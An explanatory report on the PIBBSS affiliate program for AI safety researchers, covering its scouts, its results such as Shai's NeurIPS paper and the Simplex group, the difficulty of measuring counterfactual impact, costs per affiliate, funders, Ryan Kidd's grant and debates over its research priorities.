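Shai and Rosas both came to AI safety with long experience in another science, and PIBBSS wanted to find more people like them. One model for this was Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel's recruitment of the physicist Paul Riechers and the mathematician Dan Murfet to the field. Gietelink Oldenziel is a PIBBSS board member and co-author of Shai's 2024 paper. PIBBSS credits Murfet's recruitment with starting developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms inside a network during training.

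The three researchers whom PIBBSS hired as scouts in 2024 had all worked on the internals of neural networks:

- Dmitry Vaintrob, a mathematician with a PhD from MIT, had helped develop a mathematical framework for computation in superposition, which is when a network handles more features than it has dimensions. He had also studied grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training data.
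- Lauren Greenspan, a former high-energy physicist, had studied superposition in attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens.
- Eric Winsor, a former research engineer at the AI safety company Conjecture, had worked on the polytope lens. This method divides a network's inputs into regions, within each of which the network behaves like a simple linear function.

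Their backgrounds fit the approach PIBBSS set out on its fundraising page. It wanted to understand AI systems well enough to predict their behaviour precisely and reliably, both during training and in use. It agreed with purely theoretical groups that this would take new concepts, but valued experiments with existing models more than they did. Shai's work combines new concepts with such experiments. *AI in a vat* is closer to the purely theoretical tradition, though Rosas has since contributed to experiments on transformers.

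*AI in a vat*, which appeared in April 2025, still listed PIBBSS as one of Rosas's affiliations. Little else is clear about who held affiliateships in 2025 and 2026. PrincInt's home page named no current affiliates in February 2026. It carried testimonials from six researchers, four of whom mentioned having been fellows, but none of the six mentioned an affiliateship.

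## Judging the program: results, costs and criticism

Shai's project alone achieved the main kinds of success that PIBBSS named at launch: published results, a new research group, a test of a neglected idea, and independent funding. But PIBBSS also aimed for counterfactual impact, and there is much less evidence about that.

### Results and credit

Publications are the easiest result to check. Shai's paper appeared at NeurIPS, and Dombrowski and Corlouer's study of lying appeared at a workshop of ICML, another major machine learning conference. PIBBSS says the study of lying was started and finished during the first affiliateship, so it is a clearer product of the program than Shai's paper, though a much smaller result. Neither publication shows what the researchers would have done without PIBBSS. Their other job offers and research plans when they applied would be better evidence.

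Simplex, which Shai founded with Paul Riechers, is the main example of both a new research group and independent funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants for the investor Jaan Tallinn and other donors to make, recommended $74,000 for Simplex in 2024 and $647,000 in 2026, more than it recommended for PrincInt itself that year.

However, MATS can also claim credit for Simplex. Riechers was a MATS scholar, and MATS lists Simplex among the organisations its alumni co-founded. Both programs may well have helped, but a funder who adds up their results will count Simplex twice.

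To show that the program tested a neglected idea, PIBBSS would need an experiment that the idea could have failed. Shai's experiments meet this standard. A well-documented failure would also count, because it could save other researchers from repeating the work. A program that backs risky ideas would probably have some failures, but the affiliates' best-known results don't include any.

Nora Ammann, the co-founder and former director who now sits on the board, proposed rating ideas by "Idea Readiness Level" in a comment on Ryan Kidd's *Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024). The rating is modelled on the scale engineers use for new technologies. Ammann wanted PIBBSS to take ideas from levels 1–3 to levels 5–7, where they have some initial evidence and other researchers have begun to discuss them. Ammann thinks that few other organisations help with the early levels and that ideas at the later levels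 need PIBBSS less.

Ammann called the support for Shai a "pretty great example" of this, but added that his ideas were "already relatively mature" compared with those of others PIBBSS might help. Shai already had a grant and was drawing on an established theory. His success is therefore weak evidence that PIBBSS can develop an idea from its earliest stages, but better evidence that it can speed up a promising project, especially as PIBBSS says its engineering help significantly improved the quality and pace of his experiments.

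### Why counterfactual impact is hard to measure

Selection makes any such program look better than it is, and PIBBSS chooses researchers with good judgment and strong records, who would probably do well anywhere. Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist with no stake in any of the programs, examined 17 AI safety programs, including PIBBSS, in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026). None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other control group.

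Programs that discussed their counterfactual impact had simply asked participants about it. In a MATS survey that Kidd quoted in reply, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. These answers are informative, but participants can't observe what would have happened otherwise. Thomas-Walters also pointed out that 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, so many were probably determined to enter the field anyway.

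Thomas-Walters suggests comparing applicants who were narrowly accepted with those who narrowly missed out. Luck plays a large part in who gets a place near the cutoff, so later differences are more likely to come from the program. One measure would be whether applicants work full-time on AI safety 18 months later.

In its first round, PIBBSS said it wanted to make at least two more offers but lacked the money. The people who missed out may have been a good comparison group, but there are too few of them for statistics. Suppose PIBBSS compared six affiliates with six people who narrowly missed out, and five of the affiliates but only two of the others were working on AI safety 18 months later. Even if the program made no difference and seven of the twelve were always going to be working on AI safety by then, chance would put at least five of those seven among the affiliates about 12% of the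 time.

Some commenters on the audit also argued that a program may owe most of its value to one or two exceptional people, whom a comparison of borderline applicants would miss. Thomas-Walters replied that exceptional people are also the most likely to succeed without help. Shai's case could support either argument, since he produced the program's best-known result but had funding before he joined.

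For a program of this size, detailed case histories would probably be more useful than a statistical study. PIBBSS could record each applicant's plans and other offers at the start, then ask later what had changed and why. Affiliates already submit quarterly reports, so this would take little extra work.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), a writer who has advised the Survival and Flourishing Fund on grants, gave PIBBSS as a whole a mixed review in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*. He saw "some hits" but would have liked bigger ones by then, given the number of people PIBBSS had supported. He still thought it a better bet than many similar programs because it recruits relatively senior people, most of whom need no further support afterwards. He had low confidence in this assessment.

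### What an affiliate costs

In late 2023, PIBBSS put the cost of an additional affiliate at $35,000 for six months. This included $30,000 for salary at the base rate and $5,000 for travel and other expenses. On its later fundraising page, PIBBSS gave a figure of about $50,000. The table compares these estimates with the cost of a fellow at PIBBSS and at MATS. The MATS figure is one Kidd gave when raising money for 2026.

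| Additional participant | Estimated cost | Length | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIBBSS affiliate, late 2023 | $35,000 | 6 months | $5,800 |
| PIBBSS affiliate, 2024–25 | $50,000 | 6 months | $8,300 |
| PIBBSS fellow, 2024–25 | $30,000 | 3 months | $10,000 |
| MATS fellow, 2026 | $40,800 | 12 weeks | About $14,800 |

An affiliate costs less per month than a fellow, but the programs pay for different things. MATS, for example, gives its fellows housing, meals and a $12,000 computing budget.

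The $50,000 estimate may also be out of date. PrincInt advertised pay of $6,000–10,000 a month in 2026, or $36,000–60,000 for six months. The estimate would leave $14,000 for other expenses at the bottom of that range and would not cover the salary at the top.

These are the costs of adding one more person, so they exclude the cost of most of the staff who run the program. The smallest of three budgets PIBBSS proposed in 2024 was $1.2 million for a year, covering ten fellows and an average of four full-time technical staff. PIBBSS seems to count affiliates as technical staff. If the fellows cost $30,000 each, $900,000 remains, or about $112,000 per technical post for six months. Some of the $900,000 would pay for running the fellowship and other activities, so the full cost of an affiliateship at the time was probably between $50,000 and $112,000.

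The other two budgets were $3 million for 18 months, which was the main request, and $5.1 million for two years. The first allowed for seven technical staff and the second for eight, so most of the extra money would have paid for a longer period and more fellows.

### Funders and priorities

Several of PIBBSS's funders have given money specifically for the fellowship. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, recommended $239,000 for it in March 2023. It recommended another $1,686,290 in April 2025, according to Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)*. The Cooperative AI Foundation supports a track within the fellowship.

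The affiliate program therefore depends more on money that PIBBSS can spend as it likes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has been an important source of this, though the amounts have varied:

- $186,000 in the second half of 2023
- $20,000 in 2025, plus up to $994,000 that was probably matching money
- $82,000 in 2026, plus up to $482,000 of the same kind

Matching money is hard to plan around because it depends on what an organisation can raise from others. Gavin Leech, who has volunteered on PIBBSS's admissions team, wrote on the fundraising page that, as far as he knew, PIBBSS usually had less than a year's funding in hand despite its long-term strategy. An organisation with so little in hand can't easily promise researchers a year's salary, let alone the permanent posts PIBBSS hoped to offer.

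As of January 2025, PIBBSS said it would use additional unrestricted donations to take on more fellows before more affiliates or other technical staff. It has since expanded the fellowship. In 2026, it announced a second cohort for the year, with about 20 fellows in Cape Town, while the affiliate program was not actively enrolling. Donors who want to support affiliates can earmark their gifts.

### Ryan Kidd's grant

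In September 2024, Kidd gave PIBBSS $25,000 through Manifund, a website where selected people direct donors' money to projects. Kidd was then co-executive director of MATS and is now its chief executive. He declared no conflict of interest, though MATS and PIBBSS recruit from overlapping groups of people.

Kidd argued that PIBBSS supports basic research that will often fail but could be critical if alignment is harder than he expects. Alignment might be harder if AI systems can't do useful alignment research themselves, or if their abilities suddenly advance beyond what the methods that kept them safe can handle. He considered MATS's mix of basic and applied research a better strategy overall. But MATS and the AI companies were already doing plenty of applied work, so he thought PIBBSS was right to specialise.

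Kidd's other main argument was that MATS was far from ideal for "Connectors", his term for people who link theory with experiment. It lasted ten weeks, when he thought they needed 12 to 24 months, and it chose people to suit its mentors' preferences rather than for their own ideas. AI safety organisations also rarely hire Connectors, although the few who succeed often start their own organisations.

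Kidd named Shai, Gabriel Weil and Martín Soto (who worked on decision theory) as examples of PIBBSS's success. Weil and Soto did their work through PIBBSS before the affiliate program began, so only Shai's work is evidence for the longer format.

MATS has changed since then. Its summer 2026 program lasted 12 weeks, and MATS said about 75% of fellows would continue for another 6 to 12 months. Kidd has also announced plans for a residency of one to two years for senior researchers. The affiliate program's length therefore no longer sets it apart. It remains distinctive because affiliates pursue their own agendas without a mentor.

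Kidd gave only the minimum amount so that other donors would have time to consider the project. He doubted his money would make much difference, given PIBBSS's large budget, but thought the donation was still worthwhile because major funders were moving away from this kind of research. Leech's remark about the short runway suggests that small grants may have mattered more than Kidd assumed.

### The drift towards mainstream interpretability

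Kidd worried that PIBBSS was giving up unusual basic research for mainstream interpretability, and urged it to "embrace the weird". Ammann agreed that its priorities had changed, but defended the change. After two years, Ammann was not entirely happy with PIBBSS's research output, and had seen many intriguing theories in AI safety lead nowhere because they lacked feedback from experiments. PIBBSS therefore wanted research that started from ambitious theory and then used experiments to guide it.

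Joseph Bloom, an interpretability researcher who had recently been a PIBBSS mentor, answered Kidd more directly in *Why I funded PIBBSS*. Bloom argued that a program can include some interpretability research without being taken over by it, and proposed that 10–20% of participants do experimental work, about half of them in interpretability. In Bloom's experience, theorists and experimenters learned a lot from each other at PIBBSS retreats. PIBBSS might also accept people with unusual backgrounds whom MATS would reject and who could bring new ideas to interpretability. Ammann supported a share of 10–15% and said anything above 20% would be a concern.

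These percentages refer mainly to the fellowship, so they don't settle Kidd's concern about the affiliates. Lucas Teixeira, who runs research at PIBBSS and helped shape its strategy, defended the changes as updates to the founding vision and said that new concepts remained the central focus. But he preferred research that quickly tests ideas on existing AI systems, and said that the first group of affiliates reflected this preference most strongly.

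Adam Scholl, a commenter who mentioned no tie to PIBBSS, asked whether it would have accepted scientists like Darwin, Carnot or Shannon, whose work didn't seem to depend on such quick tests. Teixeira thought it would, but added that PIBBSS had designed the affiliateship for "lower variance" than the fellowship, and that its selection more closely followed his own research taste and the scouting team's.

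Kidd's worry was partly justified for the affiliate program. PIBBSS had deliberately made it more focused than the fellowship, though the focus was on testable theory rather than interpretability specifically. Someone with a purely philosophical project would probably have had a better chance with the fellowship.

### How PIBBSS finds affiliates

Kidd had not examined how PIBBSS selected people, but he knew from MATS how difficult selection is and wanted PIBBSS to publish its process for comment. Clem, a former affiliate and mentor who led the 2024 fellowship, agreed that this was important and said PIBBSS didn't do it very well. Clem also wanted comments from outside AI safety and thought the field lacked a venue devoted mainly to basic research. PrincInt may now be helping to fill that gap, as it is the charity receiving the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 grants for *The Alignment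 Journal*.

Dušan Nešić, who runs PIBBSS's operations, replied that the fellowship uses a panel of people who know the organisation well. For the few affiliate positions, PIBBSS looked for a proven record of excellent research and relied on "word-of-mouth recommendations, and very limited public rounds". It also planned to find candidates through the reports its scouts were writing on different research fields.

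This is a sensible way to fill a few senior posts, but it favours people who already know someone at PIBBSS. Prospective affiliates would benefit from meeting PIBBSS staff and alumni before a public round opens.

### Whether AI companies would use the research

James Lucassen, another commenter who mentioned no tie to PIBBSS, doubted that basic research in agent foundations would help even if it succeeded. This field uses mathematics and philosophy to study what agents, goals and rational decisions are. Such work might matter most if AI abilities rise very suddenly. But Lucassen expected AI companies to keep using easier methods that work only if progress is gradual, so the better theory would go unused even if progress turned out to be sudden.

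He saw two ways this could turn out differently. Researchers might find evidence of a sudden rise in time to persuade companies to stop or change their plans, or agent foundations might produce a method so good that companies would prefer it anyway. He thought both were unlikely, but he didn't conclude that the research was worthless.

Kidd replied that the speed of the rise mattered less to his case than how much time remained and whether alignment methods would suddenly stop working. They also discussed whether agent foundations could help people oversee AI systems that do alignment research. Lucassen called this probably the most persuasive argument for the field.

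His objection applies less to Shai's work, which companies could use to study the models they already have. PIBBSS asks affiliates to test their theories on such models, which makes it more likely that someone will use the results. But this also brings the program closer to the mainstream research that Kidd wanted it to avoid.
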